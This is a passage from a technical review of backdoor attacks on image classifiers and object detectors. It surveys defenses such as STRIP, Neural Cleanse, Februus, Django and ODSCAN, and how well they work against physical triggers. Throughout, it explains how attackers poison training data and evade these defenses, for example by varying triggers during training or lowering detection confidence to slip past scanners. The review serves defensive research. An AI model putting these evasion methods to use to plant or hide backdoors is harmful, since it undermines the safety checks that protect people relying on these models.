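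SentiNet caught 365 of 368 successful attacks on a face recognition model with a square digital trigger. It did less well on a traffic-sign model whose trigger was a yellow flower pasted onto pictures of stop signs, catching 114 of 134 successful attacks (85%) and wrongly flagging 19 of 145 clean signs (13%). Chou and colleagues blame the weaker result on a coarse heat map, which tended to include parts of the sign as well as the flower.

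One SentiNet test used a real camera to film a banana with and without a printed patch beside it. SentiNet identified the patch in 93.7% of 541 frames and wrongly flagged 9.8% of 610 clean frames. However, the model had no backdoor. The patch was adversarial, optimized to make an ordinary model classify the image as a toaster. The test shows that SentiNet can cope with changes in a flat printed object's position and orientation. But an optimized patch attracts the model's attention far more than a scarf would, and this one lay beside the object to be recognized instead of covering part of it.

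Worn objects challenge SentiNet's assumption that the trigger is small and separate from the rest of the scene. Noise over the lower half of a face would probably confuse a clean model, so a bandana trigger could look like a harmless object that hides part of the face. SentiNet's heat map might not isolate the object either. Wenger and colleagues used CAM, a related technique, on a model with an earring trigger, and it highlighted the face in both clean and triggered photographs. They saw similar patterns in their other models. For a trigger worn on the face, the highlighted region would include the object but probably also much of the person.

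### Removing the trigger and repainting the picture

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) uses the same kind of heat map to remove the most influential region from every image, without trying to decide whether the image is suspicious. It fills the gap using a generative network trained on clean pictures, and the model then classifies the repaired image. This suits a self-driving car, which has to act on a stop sign even if someone has put a sticker on it.

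Removing regions without repainting them lowered accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. Doan and colleagues therefore set the method to remove as much as possible while keeping the accuracy loss on clean images below 2% after repainting. Choosing this setting requires some labeled clean images, but the repainting network can learn from unlabeled ones.

Doan and colleagues tested Februus on four data sets, and it reduced attack success rates from 100% to between 0% and 0.25%. The face recognition test had 170 people, and its triggers were a flag on a T-shirt and a tattoo on the face. The model's accuracy changed by at most 0.1 percentage points. They also report success against triggers covering up to 25% of the image.

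The tattoo and the flag look like physical triggers, but the researchers stamped them onto the image files in both training and testing. The heat map and the repainting network were therefore never tested on a tattoo that curved around a cheek or changed with the light. *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (2022) retested Februus, also on digital triggers, and found that the results depend heavily on which network layer supplies the heat map and on the cutoff for removing a region. Removing smaller areas preserved more accuracy on clean images but let more attacks succeed. The retest used a standard repainting function instead of the generative network, so it is not an exact replication.

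Large accessories make this compromise harder. A setting that spares clean faces may leave the edge of a bandana in place, and that edge may still activate the backdoor. Removing the whole bandana would take away much of the information that identifies the wearer, and the repainted face might match nobody on the staff. That would be acceptable at an office door, because the system would no longer mistake the intruder for the chief executive.

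Wenger and colleagues did not include SentiNet or Februus among the seven defenses they considered, so their study gives no detection rate for either method. Their photographs would be a hard test because the trigger covers or touches the features the model uses to recognize people.

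## Is the trigger's changing appearance what defeats the defenses?

A worn bandana differs from a digital square in at least four ways that could explain why the defenses failed. It looks different in every photograph, it is larger, and it resembles things that ordinary photographs contain. Wenger and colleagues also used a lot of poisoned training data to teach it to their models. Telling these causes apart requires changing one while holding the others fixed, and few experiments do that.

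The trigger's changing appearance defeats defenses that move or shrink every image before the model classifies it, but it explains the failures of Neural Cleanse, STRIP and the data filters less well. Some triggers that never change get past Neural Cleanse, and STRIP can catch a small patch whose appearance changes.

### Moving a static trigger

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, trained models on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. They poisoned 25% of the images with a trigger, a black and gray square of 3 × 3 pixels in the bottom right corner. The attack always succeeded with the square in its usual place, but its success rate fell below 50% when they moved the square by two or three pixels. Darkening the gray pixels also weakened the backdoor sharply, though brightening them did not.

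A defender who does not know the trigger can still move it by moving the whole picture. Before classification, Li and colleagues either mirrored the image left to right or shrank it by a few pixels and restored its size with a randomly placed black border. Neither change requires clean images, retraining or access to the weights.

Against the square trigger, mirroring cut the attack success rate from 100% to about 1% and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point. Shrinking by four pixels cut the success rate to under 2% but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 to 4.3 points.

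Changes that leave the trigger in place did not stop the attack. When the researchers added heavy noise, the model's accuracy on clean images fell to 36%, but the square still worked every time. Random shifts in hue, contrast, brightness and saturation left the attack success rate above 90%. If this holds for real objects, a change of lighting should disturb a trigger less than a change of position.

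Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, found a backdoor that was less fragile. They studied a published face recognition model with 2,622 identities, whose trigger was a partly transparent square. The unaltered square succeeded on 89% of photographs. They altered only the square before adding it to each photograph. Misplacing it or covering part of it lowered the success rate most, shrinking it had more effect than enlarging it, and changing its sharpness had almost none. The success rate stayed at 50% or higher for every alteration too slight to see.

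Eight volunteers also held a printed copy of the square beside their faces in front of a webcam, in positions that matched the digital versions. The printed and digital squares succeeded at similar rates, although the model was generally less confident about the printed one. For a flat trigger, position and size in the image therefore seem to matter more than whether it is printed or digital.

### Training on a trigger that moves

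An attacker can prepare for these defenses by randomly mirroring and shrinking the poisoned images during training. The table compares the attack success rates that Li and colleagues measured for the two kinds of training on one of their two networks. The symmetrical pattern comes from an attack in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels.

| Change to the test image | Square, fixed in training | Square, varied in training | Symmetrical pattern, fixed | Symmetrical pattern, varied |
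|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 98.7% | 96.4% |
| Mirrored | 0.8% | 100% | 98.8% | 97.3% |
| Shrunk by 2 pixels | 14.9% | 100% | 24.2% | 97.4% |
| Shrunk by 4 pixels | 1.5% | 100% | 4.8% | 98.7% |

Mirroring never worked as a defense against the symmetrical pattern, which looks the same in a mirror. Training on transformed images made both triggers resistant to every change in the table. The researchers also transformed the clean training images in the same way to make sure the black border did not become a second trigger.

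The defense worked again when the defender shrank images by more than the four pixels used in training. The attacker has to guess how much the defender will shrink images, but the defender probably loses some accuracy with each extra pixel.

*Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, a shorter version of the study, tests this with real cameras. Li and colleagues printed some triggered CIFAR-10 images and photographed them from near and far. The model trained on a varied trigger assigned the target label to every photograph, and the model trained on a fixed trigger did not. They show only a few photographs and report no success rate. The printed pictures are also flat, so the test covers distance but not folds or shadows.

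Wenger and colleagues also trained their face models on varied images. They rotated, shifted and mirrored the photographs, and the volunteers' poses added more variation. Mirroring would therefore have been a poor defense for those models. Shrinking might have worked only beyond the range of sizes in the training photographs.

### Does variation also hide a trigger from detectors?

Li and colleagues did not run Neural Cleanse or STRIP on the models they trained with a varied trigger. Guo and colleagues came closer to that test with a model trained on several altered versions of their "PhysicalBA" patch. STRIP detected this patch almost as well as a fixed one.

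This comes closest to an experiment that changes only how much the trigger's appearance varies, and the change made almost no difference. It covers only STRIP and a flat digital patch, so it cannot rule out an effect from bending, shadows or a turned head.

Variation also does not seem to make a trigger resemble clean content inside the model. Li and colleagues used 100 images to trace which of a network's channels contributed most to each prediction. After training with varied triggers, the network used similar channels for images with the trigger, whether or not the images had been transformed, and different ones for clean images. Wenger and colleagues suspect that worn objects do overlap with clean content inside the model. That overlap must then come from something other than variation alone, such as the kind of object.

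Two digital attacks with triggers that varied more did get past the standard defenses. In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020), the triggers varied in pattern and position, and Neural Cleanse and ABS classified every model as clean. But the attackers had also planted a backdoor for every label. Neural Cleanse compares the classes with one another, so it should find nothing unusual when every class is a target. Either the varying triggers or the backdoors for every label could therefore explain the result.

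*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) uses a generator network to make a separate trigger for each picture, and this attack defeated Neural Cleanse, STRIP and fine-pruning. A bandana's appearance also varies, but the same bandana works on many faces, whereas the generator fits each trigger to one picture. A trigger fitted to one picture may stop working when STRIP blends in another picture.

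### Size, resemblance and the amount of poison

For Neural Cleanse, the evidence on size is much clearer. Wang and colleagues found that the defense misses large static square triggers, and *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that enlarging the trigger was also enough to evade detection on handwritten digits.

Li and colleagues defeated Neural Cleanse with a static trigger, a faint, optimized pattern that covered the whole image. After they used Neural Cleanse to repair the backdoored models, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time on both networks. Mirroring the images cut the success rate to 3.6% on one and 0.7% on the other. They suggest that Neural Cleanse cannot easily reconstruct a noise-like pattern, so the trigger's texture may have mattered as well as its size.

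Trigger size doesn't explain STRIP's misses well. According to *FaceHack*, STRIP's creators showed that it performs well on static triggers of any size. The triggers in *FaceHack*, which are changes to facial expressions and features, are large but also vary and look natural, and STRIP detected at best 30% of them. Neural Cleanse identified the wrong target label for seven of the eight models.

Other triggers that resemble ordinary content have had similar success. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* uses natural image features at unusual strengths as its trigger, and STRIP's entropy scores for clean and triggered images were nearly the same. However, these triggers also spread over the image and differ between images, so none of these tests isolates the effect of resembling ordinary content.

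Two experiments deliberately changed how closely the training photographs resembled the trigger, but they measured only the effect on the attack. In the first, Wenger and colleagues removed the eyeglass wearers, which made the sunglasses backdoor less selective. In the second, from *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, a model labeled 26% of one volunteer's sunglasses photographs as a particular colleague before any poisoning. The researchers suspected that some of the colleague's photographs showed similar eyeglasses. When they removed training photographs that strongly resembled the trigger, the attack became much weaker. Running the four defenses before and after either change would show directly whether this resemblance hides a backdoor.

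In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) provide a larger set of results on the amount of poison. They reran 15 published defenses against up to five digital attacks at several injection rates. Each CIFAR-100 class makes up 1% of the data, so at an injection rate of only 1%, poison makes up half of the examples with the target label, which is the limit for Spectral Signatures.

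The table gives the average attack success rates after two of the defenses. BadExpert did little to stop the attacks, so its rates approximate those with no defense.

| Injection rate | Approximate poisoned share of the target label | After Spectral Signatures | After BadExpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33% | 41.4% | 66.8% |
| 1% | 50% | 63.5% | 73.9% |
| 5% | 84% | 79.6% | 87.9% |
| 20% | 96% | 95.3% | 98.7% |

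Spectral Signatures was 25 points better than BadExpert at the lowest rate but only 3 points better at the highest. This fits the idea that the filter stops working when poison becomes the majority. Every trigger here was digital. The comparison is imperfect because one of the five attacks keeps correct labels and could run only at the two lower rates. The shares in the second column also do not apply to that attack.

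### Later tests with physical triggers

Three later studies ran some of the same defenses on classifiers with triggers that their authors call physical or natural.

*Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* describes an attack that keeps the trigger out of the training set. The researchers photographed ten volunteers with and without seven accessories, then chose one volunteer as the source and another as the target. They added faint noise to some of the target's correctly labeled photographs, optimizing it so that these photographs would change the model in much the same way as mislabeled photographs of the source wearing the trigger accessory. When the source later wears the real accessory, the model identifies them as the target.

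For the defense tests, the team poisoned 10% of one target's photographs, and the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time without a defense. They tested four data filters: Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE (which uses robust statistics), and SCAN.

| Filter | Poisoned images removed | Clean images removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 62.2% | 15.8% | 99.7% |
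| Spectral Signatures | 97.3% | 19.8% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 73.0% | 19.5% | 99.7% |
| SCAN | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |

The percentages are consistent with a total of 37 poisoned photographs. If so, SPECTRE left 10 of them in the training data and Activation Clustering left 14, and either number was enough to keep the backdoor fully working. Spectral Signatures left one.

The filter's success is the clearest difference from the results of Wenger and colleagues, where the same method missed most of the poisoned photographs. The later attack kept poison to a small minority of the target label, as the method requires. But that poison was optimized noise instead of a photographed object, so the result does not show that the filter would catch a minority of bandana photographs.

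The team used a real accessory at run time and tested four ways of detecting it. STRIP caught none of the triggered photographs and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the others. This agrees with the earlier face study, but the backdoor responded to only one person, and that restriction can defeat STRIP even when the trigger is digital.

A newer method, IBD-PSC, amplifies the model's parameters instead of an image's pixels and checks whether the prediction stays the same. It also caught nothing and wrongly flagged 16.7% of photographs. Cognitive Distillation, which searches for the small part of an image that decides the prediction, caught 79.6% but wrongly flagged 65.3%.

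The fourth test looks for traces in an image's frequency spectrum and caught none of the triggered photographs, with a false positive rate of 0.9%. It probably did fail because the trigger was physical. Pasting a patch into a file tends to leave unusual high frequencies, while a camera records a real accessory the same way as the rest of the scene. How much the accessory's appearance varies should not affect this test.

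*Natural Backdoor Datasets* tested the four defenses from the original face study on objects already present in public photographs. Neural Cleanse did about as badly as it had on the worn objects. STRIP did worse, catching only 4% of the triggered images. The paper does not state the false positive rate, but if it was 5%, as in the earlier study, STRIP did no better than chance.

These triggers vary more than a worn bandana does, because the jeans differ from one photograph to the next. That could explain STRIP's lower rate, but so could the weakness of the backdoors, because STRIP cannot catch a trigger that has no effect. A weak backdoor can also help hide a model from Neural Cleanse. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, an attacker could evade Neural Cleanse by giving up 10% to 30% of the attack success rate.

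The most recent of the three studies, *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026), uses radio signals instead of photographs. The model it attacks identifies which of 11 schemes a transmitter used to encode its data. An amplifier clips any signal that exceeds its maximum output, so the attacker slightly raises the parts of the signal just below this limit to make the amplifier clip them. The resulting distortion, which spreads through the signal, is the trigger.

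With 5% of the training signals poisoned, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time in a simulation of the amplifier and the radio channel. Salmi and Bogucka then ran three defenses:

- Neural Cleanse gave all 11 classes an anomaly index between 0.92 and 1.13, far below the threshold of 2.
- STRIP gave clean signals an average entropy of 1.83 and triggered ones 1.81, which is too close to separate them.
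- Activation Clustering produced a silhouette score of about 0.07, where the researchers expected more than 0.4 for a successful detection.

All three results agree with the face study. A majority of poisoned samples cannot explain the Activation Clustering result, because Salmi and Bogucka clustered test signals, about a tenth of which appear to have carried the trigger. However, the original method clusters the training data separately for each label, so mixing signals from several classes could hide a difference that it would have found within one class.

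The distortion also combines three candidate causes. It differs from one signal to the next, spreads over the whole signal, and resembles the clipping that clean signals undergo in the same amplifier. Salmi and Bogucka emphasize the resemblance when they explain the clustering result, and they argue that Neural Cleanse's search cannot imitate clipping with an added pattern. A fixed distortion of the same strength would have been a useful comparison.

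### What most defenses are tested on

Abad and colleagues also reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. These papers most often used two attacks from 2017, the patch attack from *BadNets* and one that blends a pattern into the image. The newest of the five most common attacks is from 2021.

The review describes the triggers as typically visible and mentions only one that is generated dynamically, meaning that it differs from image to image. That count probably covers the most common attacks and not all 183 papers, since the sample includes SCALE-UP, which Guo and colleagues tested on an invisible pattern that differs between images. Still, researchers have usually tuned and compared their defenses on static patterns.

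Over 73% of the defenses were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In their conclusion, Abad and colleagues write that 73% used only these sets, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that most papers used three data sets. Both sets contain tiny images, so in practice researchers edit the trigger into the files. About 20% of the papers used ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, but researchers usually add a digital pattern to those too.

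About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defense and adapts to it. Li and colleagues' mirroring defense looked nearly perfect until they trained a model on mirrored triggers. This matters for physical triggers because an attacker who photographs a real object from several angles gets some of that variation without trying.

Published results may also depend on chance. When Abad and colleagues repeated the same patch attack ten times against each defense, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defenses. The clean-label study's defense results come from a single pair of volunteers, so Spectral Signatures might do noticeably better or worse on another pair.

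## How do scanners reconstruct triggers in object detectors, and how often do they find them?

The defense tests described so far used classifiers. Cars and security cameras usually rely on object detectors, where a backdoor could make the detector miss a pedestrian or label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Two scanners, Django and ODSCAN, adapt trigger inversion to detectors. A Purdue University group that competed in TrojAI's contests led the work on both.

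ODSCAN did very well in those contests, but when researchers with a rival method ran it on 216 new backdoored detectors in August 2026, it missed all of them.

### What makes a detector harder to search

Neural Cleanse looks for a patch that changes a classifier's single output, but a detector produces many outputs per image. *ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that SSD, a common detector, proposes 8,732 boxes for an image 300 pixels wide, and that filtering leaves about eight on a typical photograph.

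The detector either keeps or discards each candidate box, so a slight change to a patch usually leaves the final boxes unchanged. This makes it hard to optimize the patch using the final boxes, so both scanners use the candidate boxes from before the filtering.

The number of class pairs a scanner has to check is a bigger problem, because a backdoor may affect only one kind of object, such as stop signs. Each pair has a victim class, which the trigger affects, and a target class, which the model outputs instead. COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, has 80 classes and therefore 6,320 such pairs.

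The position of the patch also matters, because a patch on a car and a patch on a pedestrian can have different effects. If the backdoor moves a box, the scanner also has to search for where the new box will appear. A 300 × 300 pixel image can contain about two billion different boxes, so there are more than 10²⁰ combinations of target class, patch position and box destination to try on COCO.

Cheng and colleagues treat the background as a class, which lets them describe all four effects of TrojAI's triggers as relabeling. A trigger that hides a pedestrian from the detector changes "pedestrian" to "background", and one that makes the detector report a pedestrian who isn't there does the reverse. A trigger that shifts a box makes both changes, in neighboring places.

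TrojAI allowed scanners 10 minutes per model in its first round on object detection. When Cheng and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to detectors, it took 51 hours per model on average, and almost seven days on the slowest combination of detector and data. Two similar scanners, Tabor and Pixel, also took about 50 hours. ABS took only about eight minutes, although the TrojAI final report by Reese and colleagues lists it among the 50-hour scanners. ABS classified only 61% of the models correctly.

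### Most boxes ignore the trigger

Even with unlimited time, the usual search can go wrong in a detector. *Django* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2023) compared a backdoored detector's candidate boxes with and without the real trigger. In one model, 84 boxes surrounded the victim object. The trigger made the detector assign the target class to about 10 of them (12%) and hardly affected the others. One changed box is enough for the attack to succeed, because the detector can report that box and discard the rest.

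An ordinary search averages the loss over all 84 boxes. The loss for a box is −log *p*, where *p* is its confidence in the target class. Suppose the real trigger raises *p* to 0.9 in 10 boxes and leaves it at 10⁻¹⁰ in the other 74. The loss is then about 0.1 for each of the 10 boxes and 23 for each of the others, so the average is 20.3. A patch that changes nothing has an average loss of 23. The real trigger therefore scores only slightly better than no trigger, and the 74 unaffected boxes mostly determine how the optimizer changes the patch.

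When a trigger erases objects, the average loss is misleading in the opposite direction. In another model, about 85% of the boxes around the object already counted as background before anyone added the trigger. If the detector gives 71 of 84 boxes a 99% probability of being background and the other 13 only 60%, the average loss is 0.09, which makes the trigger seem to work. The detector can still report the object from one of the 13. Shen and colleagues saw this in a real search, where the loss fell below 0.1 although the patch never erased anything.

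Django replaces the average with a weighted sum. The weighted loss for box *k* is

−IoU*ₖ* · φ(*pₖ*^γ; μ, σ) · log *pₖ*

where IoU*ₖ* measures how well the box overlaps the object, from 0 to 1, γ is a fixed exponent, and φ is a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Boxes whose confidence lies near the peak of the curve count most. The curve starts out nearly flat, with μ = 0.1 and σ = 2, so confidence makes little difference to the weights at first. The optimizer adjusts μ and σ along with the patch. As the search proceeds, the curve narrows and its peak moves up, which shifts the weight to boxes that are close to changing. Boxes that have already changed lose weight.

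To avoid searching thousands of class pairs, Django first runs the model on clean images. Even without the trigger, a backdoored model tends to rank the target class among the likelier labels for victim objects. For each possible victim class, Django lists the five most likely labels for every predicted box and keeps a pair if the possible target class appears often enough. This reduced the 6,320 pairs on COCO to 93 on average. Django kept the true pair for more than 88% of the backdoored models, so this step can miss up to about one backdoor in eight.

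Shen and colleagues tested Django on 168 models from TrojAI's two object detection rounds. About half had backdoors, which relabeled or erased objects. Django's average AUROC was 0.913, compared with about 0.59 for older scanners adapted to detectors. Its AUROC ranged from 0.875 to 1 across six combinations of detector and image collection. With the ordinary loss, it dropped to 0.75 on each of three detector types, though this comparison used only eight models per type.

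Django was also slow by the contest's standard. It took 4 to 35 minutes per model, and more than 10 minutes in five of the six combinations.

An attacker who knows how Django works can evade it by training the backdoor to produce less confident detections. Shen and colleagues trained a detector to give triggered objects the target label with a confidence of about 0.51, and Django failed to detect the backdoor. The trigger still worked every time if the detector reported boxes with a confidence of 0.1 or more, but only 57% of the time if it required 0.6. The attack therefore remains effective against a system that acts on low-confidence detections.

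### ODSCAN's three phases

ODSCAN also starts by choosing likely class pairs. For each class, it takes clean images containing objects of that class, puts random patches on or near them, and records which other classes the model scores highest. It keeps the five pairs with the highest average scores. Even a random patch may push a backdoored model slightly toward the target class, because the model has learned that a small change is enough to turn the victim class into the target class.

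The scanner then tries to reconstruct a trigger for each pair. It places the patch only on or around victim objects, because Cheng and colleagues found that most TrojAI triggers stopped working far from the object, and that those that worked at a distance also worked nearby.

During the warm-up stage of ODSCAN's trigger search, every candidate box that closely overlaps the victim object has equal weight. In the main stage, ODSCAN multiplies each box's loss by the box's current confidence in the target class, so a box with confidence 0.2 has 200 times the weight of a box with confidence 0.001. In one example, the loss barely fell during 20 rounds of warm-up, then dropped sharply within the next 10 rounds, once the scanner had concentrated on the few boxes that the backdoor affected.

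ODSCAN also restricts the shape of the patch. An attacker can train a model to ignore patches that only resemble the trigger, and then a rough reconstruction has no effect. One TrojAI model responded to a gray triangle. Even when Cheng and colleagues gave Neural Cleanse the triangle's true position, size and target class, the patch it found rarely worked.

ODSCAN draws a square 5% to 10% as wide as the image and cuts off its corners along four straight lines. Eight numbers set where the lines meet the sides, so the square can become a triangle, a rectangle or a trapezoid. A sharp edge would give the optimizer no gradient, so the mask changes smoothly from 0 to 1 across each line. The optimizer adjusts the eight numbers, the patch's colors and a second mask inside the polygon together. On the model with the gray triangle, the resulting patch worked on every test image.

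Finally, ODSCAN has to distinguish backdoor triggers from adversarial patches, which can fool even a clean detector more than half the time. For example, a patch that covered part of one sign made a clean detector report a similar sign 60% of the time. ODSCAN therefore flags a model only if the patch succeeds on at least 60% of images and the model's confidence in the target class is at least 0.8.

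Confidence separates reconstructed triggers from adversarial patches imperfectly. In a comparison of five of each, the triggers had an average confidence above 0.95, and the adversarial patches averaged 0.8, which is the threshold. Adding the confidence check still raised accuracy by more than 8% on a set of 24 models.

### Results in the TrojAI rounds

Reese and colleagues report that ODSCAN classified 94% of models correctly on average, compared with 61% for adapted scanners, in an evaluation of 594 models from the two rounds. The accuracy figure appears to come from fewer than half of those models. The percentages that Cheng and colleagues give fit a total of 265 models, the size of the two public training sets. The other 329 match the hidden test sets the organizers used for the leaderboard.

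The table converts the percentages for the 265 models into counts.

| Images | ODSCAN, backdoored models found | ODSCAN, clean models flagged | Neural Cleanse, backdoored models found | Neural Cleanse, clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (COCO) | 70 of 72 | 2 of 72 | 19 of 72 | 11 of 72 |
| Synthetic street scenes | 40 of 43 | 5 of 48 | 15 of 43 | 8 of 48 |
| Aerial photographs (DOTA) | 13 of 14 | 1 of 16 | 11 of 14 | 8 of 16 |
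| All | 123 of 129 | 8 of 136 | 45 of 129 | 27 of 136 |

The adapted scanners were barely useful, since they were right for 56% to 62% of these models and always answering "clean" would have been right for 51%. ODSCAN did best on triggers that shift a box, finding all 15, and worst on triggers that make a nonexistent object appear, missing 2 of 16. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the triggers it missed had complicated patterns, so the random patches used in the first phase sometimes failed to indicate the right class.

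The leaderboard scores are stronger evidence because the contestants never saw the test models. They submitted programs, which the US standards agency NIST ran on its own machines without internet access. ODSCAN came second in round 10, with an AUROC of 0.951 against the winner's 0.963. It came first in round 13 with 0.926, and the next best entry scored 0.763. Round 13 was harder, with more detector types and image collections and all four kinds of backdoor, while round 10 had only relabeling and erasing.

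The leaderboard is also the only part of this evidence that does not come from ODSCAN's developers. Several of them co-wrote the TrojAI final report, and its account of ODSCAN repeats much of their paper. The report adds that a customized version of ODSCAN from the same group won round 10.

### Polygons added to image files

The contests are the best evidence for ODSCAN, so judging its value against physical triggers requires knowing what the contest triggers looked like. According to Reese and colleagues, the organizers made the synthetic images with a program that combined a background, such as a street photograph, with pictures of objects such as traffic signs, then added a colored polygon to an object or to the background. For the other images, the organizers inserted polygons into existing photographs. In one example from COCO, a detector misses a zebra with a patch on it but finds all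 the other zebras in the picture.

The organizers made the task harder over time by giving the polygons textures. In an aerial photograph, they placed a trigger inside a roundabout, where it could pass for public art. Every image trigger that Reese and colleagues describe, including this one, is an edit to an image file, even when the scene around it is real. The scores of 0.951 and 0.926 therefore measure how well ODSCAN finds digital triggers.

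Both scanners' developers justify their focus on patches by arguing that a patch can go on a real object, while a photo filter would require changing the whole scene. That is a good reason to study patches, but it doesn't justify studying only unchanging ones. Shen and colleagues list the restriction to static polygons as a limitation of Django.

### The retest of August 2026

*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ODSCAN on attacks that disturb a whole scene. It also introduced DistScan, a competing scanner that inspects a detector's predictions on clean images instead of reconstructing a trigger.

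They trained 216 backdoored and 72 clean detectors, using two detector types (YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN) and two image datasets (COCO and the 20-class PASCAL VOC). The GMA attack relabels every object in the image as the target class, Blinding makes all objects disappear, and Sponge fills the scene with objects that don't exist. The trigger's pattern, size and position varied between models. They kept only models whose detection nearly collapsed when the trigger was present, so weak backdoors cannot explain the results.

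ODSCAN flagged none of the 288 models, so its detection rate was 0% for every combination of attack, detector and image collection, and its false positive rate was also 0%.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested 18 more combinations of attack and detector on PASCAL VOC, where ODSCAN's average AUROC was 0.58. Twelve of these appear to be attacks on individual objects, and the other six appear to be the same scene-level attacks on two more detectors. If ODSCAN scored at chance (0.5) on those six, it averaged about 0.62 on the attacks on individual objects. That is far below its scores in TrojAI, although these attacks make the detector mislabel, miss or falsely report single objects, much as TrojAI's triggers did.

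### Do the attacks lie outside ODSCAN's assumptions?

Wang, Zhao and colleagues say ODSCAN fails mainly because it is designed for attacks that turn one victim class into one target class. Blinding and GMA affect every class, and Sponge has no particular target. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about ODSCAN and Django, and lists five published attacks that are not limited to one victim class.

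This explains the result for Sponge best. ODSCAN's search needs a target class, and a trigger that produces objects of many classes may not consistently favor any one of them. The ODSCAN paper also says that its definition of a backdoor summarizes the attacks known at the time and may not cover future ones.

This explanation is weaker for GMA. A trigger that turns every object into a bus also turns cars into buses, so "car to bus" is a valid pair for ODSCAN to find. Cheng and colleagues made this argument and tested it on 30 models with GMA backdoors, trained on TrojAI's synthetic images. ODSCAN detected 29 of them and flagged none of the 30 clean models. In the retest, it detected none of 72 models with the same attack. The same reasoning applies to Blinding, where every class turns into background.

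According to Wang, Zhao and colleagues, ODSCAN also fails on triggers such as a chessboard because it looks for a patch of one solid color. But Cheng and colleagues describe an optimizer that can give each pixel of the patch its own color. They also report that when they told ODSCAN the target class, it reconstructed a hollow circle and a small traffic sign, with patches that worked 100% of the time. The program used in the retest may differ from the method in the paper by Cheng and colleagues.

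Another explanation in the retest is that the search becomes unmanageable when the trigger's size, shape and style are all unknown. Raising the number of optimization steps from 30 to 100 did not help. This explanation would cover all the attacks, and it points to an advantage ODSCAN had in TrojAI, where contestants knew the range of trigger sizes.

The absence of false alarms in the retest also suggests that the search rarely found an effective patch of any kind. ODSCAN flagged about 6% of the clean TrojAI models, usually because it had found a strong adversarial patch. At that rate, it would have flagged about four of the 72 clean models in the retest, and the chance of flagging none would be about 1%.

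It is hard to tell whether the method or the retest's setup is at fault. The retest used the original paper's settings, which may not suit YOLOv5 or the new images. Running the same copy of ODSCAN on TrojAI's public training models, where it should find about 95% of the backdoors, would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Which assumptions would a real object satisfy?

ODSCAN makes assumptions about both the trigger and the attack, and a real object can meet some of them. The table applies these assumptions to three imagined triggers: a sticker on a stop sign that makes the detector classify the sign as a speed-limit sign, a printed T-shirt that makes it miss the wearer, and a ball that makes it miss every object in the scene.

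| ODSCAN's assumption | Sticker on a sign | Printed T-shirt | Ball in the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger fits in a square at most 10% as wide as the image | Yes, unless the sign is very close | Only if the wearer is far away | Depends on distance |
| It has one shape and one pattern | Roughly, when seen from the front | No, because cloth folds | No, unless the ball is plain |
| It works on or next to the victim | Yes | Yes | Yes, as it works anywhere |
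| One victim class turns into one target class | Yes | Yes, "person" to "background" | No, every class disappears |

The sticker is most like a TrojAI trigger because it is flat, small and attached to its victim. A square sticker appears as different four-sided shapes from different angles, and ODSCAN's polygon can match any of these shapes, but only one at a time. One shape may still be enough if the model learned to respond to the sticker from many angles.

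Size is probably the main difficulty with clothing triggers. A square 10% as wide as a square image covers only 1% of it, while a T-shirt on a person near the camera covers much more. ODSCAN might succeed with a patch that imitates part of the print, but Xiang and colleagues found with sunglasses that part of a trigger is not always enough.

The last row depends on the attacker's goal, not on the trigger object. Detector Collapse, the attack from which the retest took Blinding and Sponge, used a real basketball as the trigger, but an attacker could also train a detector to miss only the person holding the same ball.

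A defender needs the same resources to scan for digital and physical triggers. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) criticizes both scanners for requiring the model's weights and training data. The data requirement is mild, because a few clean images of each class are enough, and a buyer could photograph these. Shen and colleagues used 10 per class, and Cheng and colleagues usually used 20.

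In ODSCAN's closest test to an everyday trigger, Cheng and colleagues trained 40 detectors to falsely report something, such as a bus, when two ordinary objects, such as a traffic light and a sign, appeared together. ODSCAN identified 39 of the 40 and raised no false alarms. The researchers explain that it can reconstruct a patch that closely resembles one of the two objects. However, the test used TrojAI's synthetic images, where a program pastes in the objects, so the traffic light did not vary as a real one would between noon and dusk.

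A physical trigger should be easier to reconstruct than TrojAI's in one respect. ODSCAN needs its polygons because an attacker can train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. If the trigger is a physical sticker, the model has to respond to it as its appearance varies, so a patch that only approximates the sticker may also work.

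## Can a backdoored object detector be caught without reconstructing the trigger?

Because trigger inversion depends on assumptions about the trigger, Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders need other kinds of method alongside it.

Several methods check object detectors for backdoors without reconstructing the trigger. Some alter each input image at run time and see how the detections change. Others examine the trained model once, before deployment.

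### Blending other objects into each box

According to Abbasi and colleagues, a defender can adapt STRIP to object detectors by looking for detections that persist under noise or overlays. But a trigger may affect only one of a detector's many bounding boxes.

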